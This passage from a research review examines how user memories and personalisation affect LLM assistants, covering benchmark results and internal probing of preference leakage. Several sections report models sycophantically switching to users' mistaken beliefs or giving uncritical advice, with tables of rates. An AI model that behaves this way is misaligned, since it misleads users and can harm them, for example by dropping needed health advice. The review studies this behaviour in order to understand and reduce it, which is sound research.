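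Because there is no single correct answer, two LLM judges score each response from 0 to 4 on five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable uncertainty, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memory. None of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 15 or more out of 20 from either judge. Every model scored lowest on asking for the missing information.

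The models did best when the preference depended on the setting, averaging almost 15, and worst on changing habits, averaging between 10 and 11. On changing habits, they scored over 3.5 for faithfulness but at most about 1 for suitable uncertainty and 0.7 for asking. They recounted the user's history accurately and then gave firm advice, as if the latest phase would last.

A fixed rule wouldn't solve the problem. Following the latest statement would discard Greg's other preference, which is still valid. Following the majority of memories would often come down to chance, because when preferences depended on the setting, the memories were evenly split in 28.0% of cases, and the margin was at most one memory in 71.5%.

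Agreement about how to score these responses was also limited. Two people who scored a sample from 0 to 4 were within one point of each other on 85.8% of the scores, but two people choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time. This agreement was lowest, at 80.5%, when sources disagreed.

The scoring also rewards caution, which is more appropriate for some conflicts than others. Yang and colleagues distinguish between serious matters, where an assistant should verify before it acts, and minor ones, where a conditional or easily reversed suggestion is enough. If the vegan user has praised both a quiet café and a noisy one, she may well prefer a guess she can correct to being asked which kind she is in the mood for.

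## Tests with mistaken beliefs in memory

Suppose the vegan user told her assistant that spirulina, an edible blue-green alga, gives her all the vitamin B12 she needs. Many people believe this, but most of the B12 in spirulina is in a form the human body can't use. Months later, she asks which supplements a vegan should take. Her diet and her belief about spirulina are both in memory, and both are relevant to the question. The assistant can take her word about her diet, since she knows it best. But if it leaves out B12 because of what she said about spirulina, its answer will be wrong and could harm her health.

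A taste or style preference can't be false, so the only question is whether it applies, but a mistaken belief can also make the answer wrong. The assistant doesn't have to ignore the belief. A good answer might mention spirulina because the user relies on it, then explain why it isn't enough. The belief may affect what the answer explains, but it should not change the conclusion. If it does, the answer is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. OP-Bench, PersistBench and PRISK each have a part on sycophancy, but other studies examine it more closely.

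### When the history is only close to the question

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced PFQABench, which has 500 users with long chat histories. It pairs 500 personal questions, which a model can answer only from the history, with 500 factual questions, whose answers are the same for everyone. The factual questions come from two collections of questions that require combining several facts.

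Sun and colleagues chose factual questions close in meaning to each user's history, so that models would be more likely to use the history when answering. For every past conversation, they retrieved the ten closest questions. They then ranked each user's candidates by how often they were retrieved and how close their best match was, and sampled one from the top 100. The history is therefore about a similar topic to the question but doesn't contain the answer.

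The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all from 2024, with four ways of putting the history or a summary of it into the input. Factual accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 40.4% and fell as the input included more of the history.

The main results don't include accuracy without the history, so they don't show how much of this failure the history caused. A steering method published with the benchmark, which removes the history's influence inside the model, raised factual accuracy to at least 75% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and method. This is indirect evidence that the models could have answered many of the questions correctly without the history.

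The prompts are a bigger problem because they told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history" or the summary, even when neither contained the answer. A model that followed this instruction and replied that the history didn't mention the subject would get no credit, although it had not adopted a false belief. The histories also weren't designed to contain false beliefs. PFQABench shows that models can lose a lot of accuracy when a prompt tells them to look for facts in the user's history, but it provides little evidence about mistaken beliefs.

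A simulation in the same paper has a similar weakness. Small models played students and larger ones played teachers, and the students' final accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had a user's history. But teachers with a history were told to give a concise answer, while those without one were told to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation. The students may have learned less because their lessons were shorter.

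### When memory contains the belief

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tests models by placing mistaken beliefs in the user's history. Its benchmark, MIST, has 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which crowd workers largely agreed. For each science or medical question, a language model chose a plausible wrong option and wrote a misconception that would lead to it. For each dilemma, the model wrote a belief that would lead someone to endorse the immoral action.

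Two more copies of a model then acted out a conversation in which the user asserts the belief and the assistant politely corrects it. In one, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in both RNA and DNA, and the assistant replies that in DNA it pairs with thymine. The tested model later got the exam question about DNA in one of three ways: alone, after the full conversation, or with memories that a commercial system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) extracted from the conversation.

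MIST's main measure, the sycophancy rate, is a narrower version of PERG's breakage rate. It counts only answers that switch from the right option to the wrong option the user favoured.

GPT-5.2, for example, got about 190 of the 200 dilemmas right when asked alone. With memories from Mem0, it switched to the user's side on about 78 of those, for a sycophancy rate of 41%. These are the rates for all five models, tested in March 2026:

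| Model | Moral: full conversation | Moral: Mem0 | Moral: MemOS | Moral: Zep | Science: full conversation | Science: Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% | 3.5% | 14.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 6.4% |

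When Bensal and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 again without any history, it still switched to the user's option on about 1% of questions, so some switching is due to chance. Including the full conversation did not raise that rate on science questions. The memory systems led to more sycophancy than the full conversation in nearly every case. The exception is MiniMax 2.5, which was slightly less sycophantic on science with MemOS (4.9%) than with the full conversation.

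The effect is far larger on moral dilemmas than on science questions. One likely reason is that the dilemmas have only two options, so any changed answer agrees with the user. Another is that a view about how to act depends partly on values, and a model may reasonably give more weight to a user's values than to her views on DNA. The science results are better evidence of how models handle factually wrong beliefs, and on those questions the memory systems added at most 11 points.

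*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reported larger losses on factual questions. Three of its five tasks test whether a model can keep a memory from deciding an answer. In the factual task, the memory is a natural remark that favours a wrong answer. For instance, a user's fondness for a city might lead a model to name it as a country's capital. The sycophancy rate here is the share of answers that follow the memory when they shouldn't.

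| What the model receives | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: sycophancy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 49.1% | 27.4% | 74.3% | 18.7% |
| Full conversation | 30.6% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 32.7% |
| Memories (range over seven systems) | 26.0–36.0% | 44.5–64.7% | 56.3–63.4% | 32.0–42.7% |

The models sometimes gave the favoured wrong answer without any memory, so only the increase over the first row is due to the added text. The full conversation alone produced most of that increase. Some memory systems did slightly better than the full conversation and others did worse. In MIST, by contrast, the full conversation did almost no harm on science.

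The difference may come from what the assistant said at the time. In MIST's standard conversations, the assistant contradicts the user in each reply, so a model that reads the whole conversation also reads the right answer. A casual remark about a favourite city gives an assistant nothing to correct. MIST provides some support for this explanation. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant agree with the user instead, sycophancy after the full conversation rose from 6.1% to 15.5% on the dilemmas, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% on science, so other differences, such as the strength of the models, probably matter too.

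### How memory loses the correction

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the added sycophancy to extraction, the step in which a memory system turns a conversation into short notes. On the dilemmas, Mem0 reduced each conversation to an average of 1.3 notes and 47 tokens. If the notes record mainly what the user said, the DNA conversation becomes a note that the user thinks adenine pairs with uracil, without the assistant's correction.

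Zep retained the assistant's corrections better than Mem0 did. On the dilemmas, sycophancy with Zep was 24.8% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 15.7% when it had firmly disagreed. With Mem0, it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. But when the user admitted the mistake herself, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, because Mem0 recorded her retraction.

Extraction is not the only thing that separates a memory system from a plain conversation. A memory system also presents its notes differently, as a list of available memories before the question. Bensal and colleagues varied the text and the prompt separately, with these sycophancy rates on the dilemmas:

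| Text about the user | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted memories adds 15.1 points under the minimal prompt and 9.8 under the memory prompt, about 12 on average. Switching from the minimal prompt to the memory prompt adds 8.8 points with the conversation and 3.5 with extracted memories, about 6 on average. So extraction accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise from 12.6% to 31.2%, and the prompt for the rest. Presenting a user's words as memories makes a model more likely to follow them, even when the correction is still present.

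Which parts of the conversation are kept probably matters more than the shortening itself. When a language model summarised the conversations instead, sycophancy on the dilemmas was on average 57% of the rate with extracted memories, with no clear trend between light and heavy compression.

MemSyco-Bench includes a task in which the past conversation contains both the user's view and evidence against it. For example, a user's favourite laptop might have worse specifications than another. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a memory system called LightMem retrieved only the user's preference in 89% of cases. Without the evidence, the model got none of those cases right.

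Retrieving the evidence didn't guarantee a correct answer either. A-Mem, another memory system, always retrieved both the user's belief and the correction for Qwen3-8B, but the model was right only 25.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 82.6% of the time with the same system. A memory system can therefore cause the error by leaving out the correction, but a weak model may agree with the user even when it has the correction.

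Stored statements can also improve answers. When the user in MIST was right, extracted memories corrected between 38% and 43% of the science answers that were initially wrong, and the full conversation corrected 40%. The models seem to rely on what the user said whether or not it is true, so simply reducing that influence would remove some of these corrections along with the errors.

### When memory contains no belief about the question

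Most of what an assistant stores about a person is unrelated to any false claim. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material still makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the model had to answer in at most 75 words. The models answered without context, with a student's full history, or with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that history. GPT-4o judged whether the advice suggested that the user had done anything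 wrong, and advice that didn't was counted as sycophantic.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

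The paper gives the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro as 45%. This is a regression coefficient for a yes-or-no outcome, so it means 45 percentage points. The share of advice without any hint of wrongdoing rose from about 30% to about 75%. The increase doesn't measure acceptance of false claims, since the test contained no stored belief about the dilemmas.

Because of how the regression handles gender and politics, the coefficient strictly applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberals, just 8 of the 38. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so the average for all participants may be similar to this figure.

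The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the full histories did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user, which would fit the effect of the memory prompt in MIST. Models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more or less agreeable. Even unrelated synthetic conversations made three of the models 5 to 15 points more agreeable.

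In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (March 2026), Kelley and Riedl report a more reassuring result on factual questions. They gave nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy. The prompt ended with the user saying she strongly believed a particular wrong answer. The personalised version also included an invented description of her, with details such as her age, job, education and personality. Kelley and Riedl conclude that this description did not systematically increase agreement with the wrong answer, and that her stated belief drove the agreement.

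The same kind of description did have an effect in simulated debates, where an LLM judge found the personalised reply more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons (50% would mean no difference). For one model, Qwen3-235B, Kelley and Riedl replaced the description with a short text about Washington, DC, and the effect vanished. PERG lacks this kind of control with an impersonal fact. In the student study, by contrast, synthetic conversations did have an effect, but they averaged about 34,000 tokens, while the Washington text was 136 words long. A model might be unaffected by a short, unrelated paragraph and still become more agreeable after a very long conversation.

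### Whether the studies disagree

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears once it is clear what each comparison changes.

| Study | What the researchers add | Where the wrong belief is | What the model writes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensal and colleagues | The belief, in a conversation or memories | In the past | A multiple-choice answer | With memories, usually small on science and large on moral dilemmas |
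| Xiang and colleagues, factual task | A remark that favours a wrong answer | In the past | A factual answer | Accuracy falls by 11 to 23 points |
| Jain and colleagues | A real history or profile | Nowhere | Short personal advice | Up to 45 points more uncritical advice |
| Kelley and Riedl, factual task | An invented description of the user | In the current request, with or without the description | A multiple-choice answer | No systematic increase in agreement |

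Kelley and Riedl keep the wrong belief fixed and add information about the person who holds it, while Bensal and colleagues add the belief itself, so both results can be true. In the spirulina example, telling the assistant that the user is a 34-year-old teacher may not make it more likely to accept her claim about B12, but a stored note of the claim may well do so.

Neither study shows whether a belief influences the model more when the user states it in the request or when it comes from memory. Saying "I strongly believe" puts more pressure on the model to agree than a stored note does, but it also marks the claim as the user's opinion. A model may mistake a stored note for background information. A researcher could settle this by asking the same questions with the belief absent, stated in the request, or stored in memory, each with and without a profile of the user.

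The studies seem to disagree about blame. Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the Reddit forum in which readers had found the poster at fault. A judge compared answers written with and without a description of the user, and the personalised answer put more responsibility on the user in 50.3% of comparisons. None of the nine models showed a significant difference. In the student study, however, four of the five models became more lenient when given a history or a profile.

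The length of the answers may explain part of this. Kelley and Riedl asked for about 250 words, and their personalised answers were warmer and more hedged but no less critical. In 75 words, a model that writes two sentences of sympathy may have no room for the criticism. The instruction to personalise is another possible cause, since Kelley and Riedl gave none. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini also changed little when they received the full histories without it. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Scout became much more lenient with the full histories alone. Running the students' profiles again without the instruction, at both lengths, would separate the two causes.

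## What happens inside the model

The tests described so far score finished answers, so they can't explain why a model put a joke in a letter to the tax office. The model may have lacked the information that a joke was out of place (a failure of knowledge), had that information but still selected a joking tone (decision), or selected a serious tone but failed to keep to it (generation). In September 2026, Haeun Jang, Yonghyun Jun and Hwanhee Lee tried to separate these possibilities by measuring each stage in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*. They concluded that the failure lies in the decision, which goes wrong when the model also has to write an answer.

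The analysis used the 390 messages in BenchPreS and 150 requests from RPEval. The RPEval requests came in two versions, one with stated preferences and one in which the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations. The correct label for each preference was Apply or Suppress. The four main models, from Ministral-3-8B to Gemma-4-31B, are open models of modest size. Part of the analysis requires a model's internal numbers, which outsiders can't access for models such as GPT-5, so the results may not hold for the largest assistants.

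### Labels and answers

Jang and colleagues ran each model in three ways: writing only the labels, writing only the answer, and writing the labels followed by the answer. GPT-5.4 rated leakage in the answers from 1 (no unsuitable preference visible) to 10 (unsuitable preferences throughout). These are the results on BenchPreS:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly: labels only | Labels, then answer | Leakage: answer only | Labels, then answer |
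|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 8.62 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.83 |

When Gemma wrote only labels, it marked 99% of the unsuitable preferences as Suppress, but its answers scored 9.44 for leakage. This score measures how severe the leakage is in the whole answer, not the share of unsuitable preferences that appear in it. On RPEval's stated preferences, the four models labelled 74% to 81% of the unsuitable ones correctly, and their answers scored between 8.05 and 8.87.

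The prompts may account for part of this gap. The labelling prompt explains that a preference is unsuitable if it is irrelevant or conflicts with the norms of the situation. The answer prompt asks for a response that "naturally reflects what is appropriate for the user" and only briefly tells the model to consider relevance. A fairer comparison would include the same explanation in both prompts.

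### What a probe can read

As a model processes its input, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe trained on some preferences can predict the labels of preferences it was not trained on, the hidden states must contain information related to those labels.

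Jang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the labelling task and tested them on hidden states from the answering task. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random suitable preference above a random unsuitable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Ministral-3-14B, this probability was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and the other models showed the same pattern. The training and test data shared no request or preference text, and probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

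They conclude from this that the models don't lack the knowledge. But the probe could be using an easier clue than whether the preference fits the request. GPT-4.1 phrased RPEval's strong preferences more emphatically than its weak ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting emphasis. In BenchPreS, a preference for emojis probably doesn't suit most of the formal messages, so a probe could learn that such preferences rarely apply. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this, because it also removes the connection between the labels and these clues. A better control would be to delete the request and run the probe again. If the probe still did well, it would be detecting something about the preference alone.

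Even if a probe measures the right thing, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The models sometimes did badly on the unsuitable preferences that the probe classified most confidently.

### Deciding before answering

When a model writes its labels before its answer, a researcher can check whether the answer follows them. A wrong label that the answer follows is a decision error, and a correct label that the answer contradicts is a generation error. Jang and colleagues found more decision errors than generation errors in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The labels were also usually less accurate than when the model wrote only labels. Ministral-3-8B, for example, correctly labelled 84% of BenchPreS's unsuitable preferences when it wrote only labels, but 19% when it also wrote an answer.

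The leakage scores complicate this conclusion. Gemma's leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83 when it wrote labels before answering. Biased decisions can't fully explain the 9.44, because Gemma's written decisions were mostly right. Perhaps a model that goes straight to the answer never makes a separate decision about each preference, and writing labels forces it to make one. Assistants don't normally write such labels, so the error counts describe an unusual situation. Bad decisions explain Ministral-3-8B's leakage better, because it mislabeled most unsuitable preferences and its leakage stayed high even when it wrote labels first.

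More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Two reasoning models carried out both steps, writing the labels in their reasoning and only the answer in the output. Decision errors were still their most common type of error, and their leakage scores were between 4.96 and 6.54. On BenchPreS, GPT-OSS-20B's leakage score was almost the same with a small reasoning budget (8.04) as with a large one (8.06).

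### The decision score

Labels can get worse for two reasons. A model may become less able to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or it may distinguish them as well as before but lean more towards Apply, which is a bias. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues adapted signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements. When the model is about to write a label for a preference, they calculate

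s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

where p is the probability the model gives each label. At s = 0, the labels are equally likely. At s = −1.5, Suppress is about 4.5 times as likely as Apply. The model chooses Apply whenever s is above 0.

The numbers below are invented. They cover four preferences for the letter to the tax office, first when the model writes only labels and then when it must also write the letter.

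| Preference | Correct label | Score, labels only | Score, letter also requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paragraphs | Apply | +3 | +5 |
| Bold type for dates | Apply | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Jokes | Suppress | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Emojis | Suppress | −3 | −1 |

Every score rises by 2, so the model now applies the preference for jokes, which it would have suppressed before. The ranking is unchanged, with both suitable preferences still above both unsuitable ones, so the model is as sensitive as it was. Subtracting 2 from every score would restore its earlier behavior. If the score for bold type had instead fallen to −1 while the score for jokes rose to +1, the ranking would be wrong, and subtracting a constant from every score couldn't correct it.

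Bias is measured by the average rise in the scores, with suitable and unsuitable preferences weighted equally. Sensitivity is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random suitable preference scores above a random unsuitable one. In the table, the bias is 2 and the AUC is 1 in both columns.

### How far the scores moved

Jang and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked only for labels, the second asked for the same labels and the sentence "Task completed." as a neutral control, and the third asked for the same labels and a personalised answer. The researchers read the scores before the model began writing the sentence or answer, so only the instruction to write it could affect the scores. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences in the list, which prevented one mistake from leading to another.

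This table shows the average change in score compared with the first prompt:

| Model | BenchPreS: answer | BenchPreS: fixed sentence | RPEval stated: answer | RPEval stated: fixed sentence | RPEval implied: answer | RPEval implied: fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | +3.03 | +0.11 | +0.97 | −0.17 | +1.23 | −0.08 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +2.44 | +0.19 | +1.04 | −0.08 | +1.45 | +0.05 |
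| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.26 | +0.10 | +0.69 | −0.05 | +0.54 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +5.17 | −0.47 | +0.30 | −1.06 | +1.13 | −1.07 |

The request for an answer moved the scores towards Apply in all 12 cases. A rise of 3.03 multiplies the odds of Apply by about 21. The fixed sentence had little effect on the first three models, so merely having a second step doesn't explain their shift. On RPEval, it lowered Gemma's scores by about 1, so Gemma's shift on stated preferences would be 1.36 instead of 0.30 when compared with that control.

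Sensitivity changed much less. The AUC fell in nine of the 12 cases, but never by more than 0.068, and only one drop exceeded the researchers' margin for noise. Some margins were wide, up to 0.122, so asking for an answer may also have slightly reduced sensitivity. This is most plausible for Ministral-3-8B, whose AUC fell by about 0.05 to 0.07 on all three datasets.

A simple bias towards Apply doesn't explain one result. When Gemma had to write an answer after its labels, the share of BenchPreS's suitable preferences that it labelled Apply fell from 88% to 64%, when such a bias should have raised it. The wording of the labelling prompts may be responsible, because it differed between the two conditions in this comparison but stayed the same in the decision-score measurements.

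The instruction to personalise the answer could itself push a model towards the Apply label. Jang and colleagues tested this on Ministral-3-14B with a plainer instruction to address the request fully and be consistent with the labels. The shift fell from 2.44 to 1.62 on BenchPreS, from 1.04 to 0.70 on RPEval's stated preferences, and from 1.45 to 0.35 on the implied ones. The original wording therefore accounted for about a third of the first two shifts and three-quarters of the last. Even with the plainer instruction, the share of BenchPreS's unsuitable preferences that the model labelled Apply rose from 21% to 45%.

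Another version replaced the fixed sentence with the sum 3 + 3 + 9, which raised the scores by an average of 0.47, so having any real task may contribute to the shift. Writing a letter is much harder than adding three numbers, so a longer task unrelated to the user, such as summarising a news article, would be a stricter control.

### Subtracting the shift

If the shift causes the leakage, removing it should help. Jang and colleagues estimated the average shift for each model and dataset on a fifth of the items, then subtracted that one number from every score before the model chose its labels. On BenchPreS, the share of unsuitable preferences labelled correctly rose from 15% to 71% for Ministral-3-8B and from 86% to 95% for Gemma. On RPEval's stated preferences, the gains were smaller and had a cost:

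| Model | Unsuitable labelled correctly | Suitable labelled correctly | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 55% → 70% | 66% → 63% | 5.37 → 4.94 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 66% → 76% | 89% → 84% | 5.05 → 4.72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73% → 79% | 98% → 95% | 5.37 → 5.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% → 75% | 99% → 99% | 4.68 → 4.68 |

Although three of the models now suppressed an extra 3% to 5% of the suitable preferences, GPT-5.4 rated the answers as following suitable preferences at least as well as before. But leakage fell by less than half a point on the 10-point scale.

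Overall accuracy on these labels rose from 57% to 68% for Ministral-3-8B, but this overstates the improvement. About 80% of the preferences in the set are unsuitable, so a model that labelled everything Suppress would score about the same. If suitable and unsuitable preferences count equally, the gain is 6 points for Ministral-3-8B, 2.5 for Ministral-3-14B, 1.5 for Qwen and zero for Gemma.

The correction supports the claim that biased labels cause some of the leakage, at least when the model writes labels. It is harder to use in a product because it needs labelled examples and access to the scores. The right size of correction also depends on the kind of request. Gemma's shift was 5.17 on BenchPreS and 0.30 on RPEval's stated preferences, so a correction estimated on one would be badly wrong for the other.

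### When models overlook preferences

A model biased towards Apply may still fail to use some of what it knows about a user. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), who did not create RPEval, tested 1,000 preferences. They asked about each preference directly, such as whether the user had seasonal allergies, and separately made a request it should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. With the user's whole chat history in its input, GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% of the preferences it could recall. When Mem0 extracted the facts first, the model acted on 54.6%.

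These preferences were scattered through long histories, while the decision-score experiments used short lists of preferences that the model had to go through one by one. A model may overlook a preference in a long history and overuse it in a short list. The direct question also tests only recall, so a model could answer it correctly without recognising that an allergy matters for a picnic.

### Repeating words from the input

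An earlier explanation for over-personalisation is that models tend to repeat what is in their input. Feng and colleagues, who made RPEval, call this attraction bias and consider it the main cause of the failures they found. Their evidence is a single case, in which a user who likes a lively home and often hosts reunions asks for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without this information about the user, but became much more likely with it. A model that had wrongly judged the preference relevant would also use these words more, so the case doesn't establish why they became more likely.

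Their explanation builds on *Llama See, Llama Do*, in which Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models a short text followed by an unfinished sentence. For example, they put "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of", which made "Asia" a more likely next word. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, occurred even when the added text was one random word, such as "Promotion". The added words became 10 to 100 times more likely, but their probabilities typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so many remained unlikely.

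Niu and colleagues traced the effect to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They found 36 of these heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capital cities. When the input included a distracting sentence, the distracting word ranked about 38th on average among candidates for the next word. When they switched off the 36 heads, the distracting word fell to about 1,290th, while the correct answer stayed first. They tested only single-word answers and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

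Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models, using opinions as well as facts. The models were more likely to respond with a sentence if it had appeared in the input, even when it was false or answered a different question. The effect was weaker in larger models, and switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads greatly reduced it.

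Feng and colleagues guessed, to explain their own results, that stronger models overuse preferences because they pay more attention to context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the effect of model size depends on the kind of text added. Between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters), the pull of random words more than doubled, while the pull of false statements about the question fell by about three-quarters. The pull of true but irrelevant sentences, which are the closest to an irrelevant preference, grew by about 50% over the whole range, according to the fitted curve. This gives the guess some support, but these are older models that only continue text, so the trend may not extend to today's assistants.

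Hu and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they call memory hijacking. In OP-Bench, models attended more than twice as much to the memories as to the question. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can attend to text without using it in its answer.

### Whether the explanations compete

Entrainment and Apply bias mostly describe different parts of the process. Entrainment affects which words are likely to appear in the answer, whereas Jang and colleagues measured Apply bias before the model had written any of it. The preferences were also the same under all three prompts, so a general tendency to repeat them can't easily explain why the scores rose only when the prompt asked for an answer.

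A letter that wrongly uses the nickname "Rambo" could result from a labeling error or a generation error. The model might wrongly label the preference for the nickname Apply and then use it. Or it might correctly label the preference Suppress but write the nickname anyway because it is in the input. Entrainment could help explain this second error, and it might also matter more when the model writes no labels, as in ordinary use.

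Word repetition can't explain every failure. In BenchPreS, a model given a preference for humour wrote a salad-bar joke to a tenant-screening company, and the preference probably contained none of the joke's words. The model seems to have followed the preference as an instruction, which fits Apply bias better than repetition does. Feng and colleagues include repeated styles in their attraction bias, but the entrainment experiments measured only repeated words and sentences. A researcher could test the connection by switching off the entrainment heads while a model writes BenchPreS messages. If nicknames disappeared but jokes remained, repetition would explain only the nicknames.

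Apply bias doesn't explain all the differences between models either. In Yoon and colleagues' BenchPreS results, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B used suitable preferences about equally often, but GPT-5.2 applied far fewer unsuitable ones. A model that was merely more inclined to apply preferences would use more of both kinds, so these two models seem to differ in sensitivity.

### Why the labelling results differ

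Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly labelled only 12% of the preferences it should have ignored. Jang and colleagues found that even Ministral-3-8B got 81% of RPEval's stated preferences right. Ministral is newer but small, so progress between generations is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

One difference is that GPT-5's 12% comes from judging one preference at a time, while the later study gave the models about five preferences per request. RPEval also has lists made up entirely of irrelevant preferences, and all four models did better on them:

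| Model | Irrelevant preference alone | Irrelevant preferences in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 26% |

A list may help because the model can compare the preferences with one another. The list results are also the fairer comparison with the later study, and using them makes the gap considerably smaller for every model except GPT-5.

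The number of labels probably matters as well. Jang and colleagues merged Support and Dominate into Apply. Both labels were already wrong for an irrelevant preference, so merging them can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. But it removes a middle option that a model might choose whenever the right label is unclear, since RPEval's prompt describes Support as trying to do the task while "integrating or partially retaining past preferences". Merging also raises the accuracy of random guessing from a third to a half.

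The prompts also describe the model's role differently. RPEval's prompt describes the model as a personalised assistant choosing an "answer strategy", while the later prompt describes it as an expert at judging whether preferences apply and explains what makes one unsuitable. Asking for an answer can by itself shift labels towards Apply, so RPEval's wording may have produced the same bias. Changing the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on irrelevant preferences from 6% with RPEval's basic prompt to 12% with a reminder to decide whether to use the preference, and to 28% with a worked example and step-by-step reasoning.

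Translation could also have contributed. RPEval was originally in Chinese, and Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate it into English, then corrected the translation by hand. The translation may have changed how emphatic the preferences sounded, but it's unclear whether that would make them easier or harder to label. A researcher could measure the effect of each difference by giving GPT-5 the same English lists with each of the two prompts, then repeating the test with three labels and with the Chinese originals.

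## How these failures differ from instruction-following failures

When the vegan user asks for a one-sentence definition of inflation and gets three paragraphs, the assistant has made an ordinary instruction-following error, because it didn't carry out a command that applied to her request. When it puts a joke in her letter to the tax office, it has followed a saved preference that didn't apply. Training a model to comply more reliably should reduce the first error but could make the second more common.

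### Commands and preferences

Researchers often measure instruction following with commands that software can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has about 500 prompts with commands such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which adds 58 new kinds of command so that a model can't score well just because it was trained on the familiar ones. In both tests, every command applies to the request it comes with, so carrying out more commands always raises the score.

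A saved preference may not apply to the current request. A user who says she likes jokes may not say when she wants them, so the model has to work out when the preference applies before deciding whether to act on it. Under-personalisation is close to an instruction-following failure. PERG's alignment failure rate, for example, is much like a count of instructions the model didn't follow. Over-personalisation has no equivalent in IFEval or IFBench, because neither test gives a model credit for not following an instruction.

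Okite and colleagues made a related distinction when they excluded constraints from PERG. They also told GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the preferences, that a valid preference must make sense in subjects other than the question's own. This requirement allows a preference for concise answers, which suits a law question as well as an algebra problem, but rules out a preference for the elimination method, which suits only one kind of equation.

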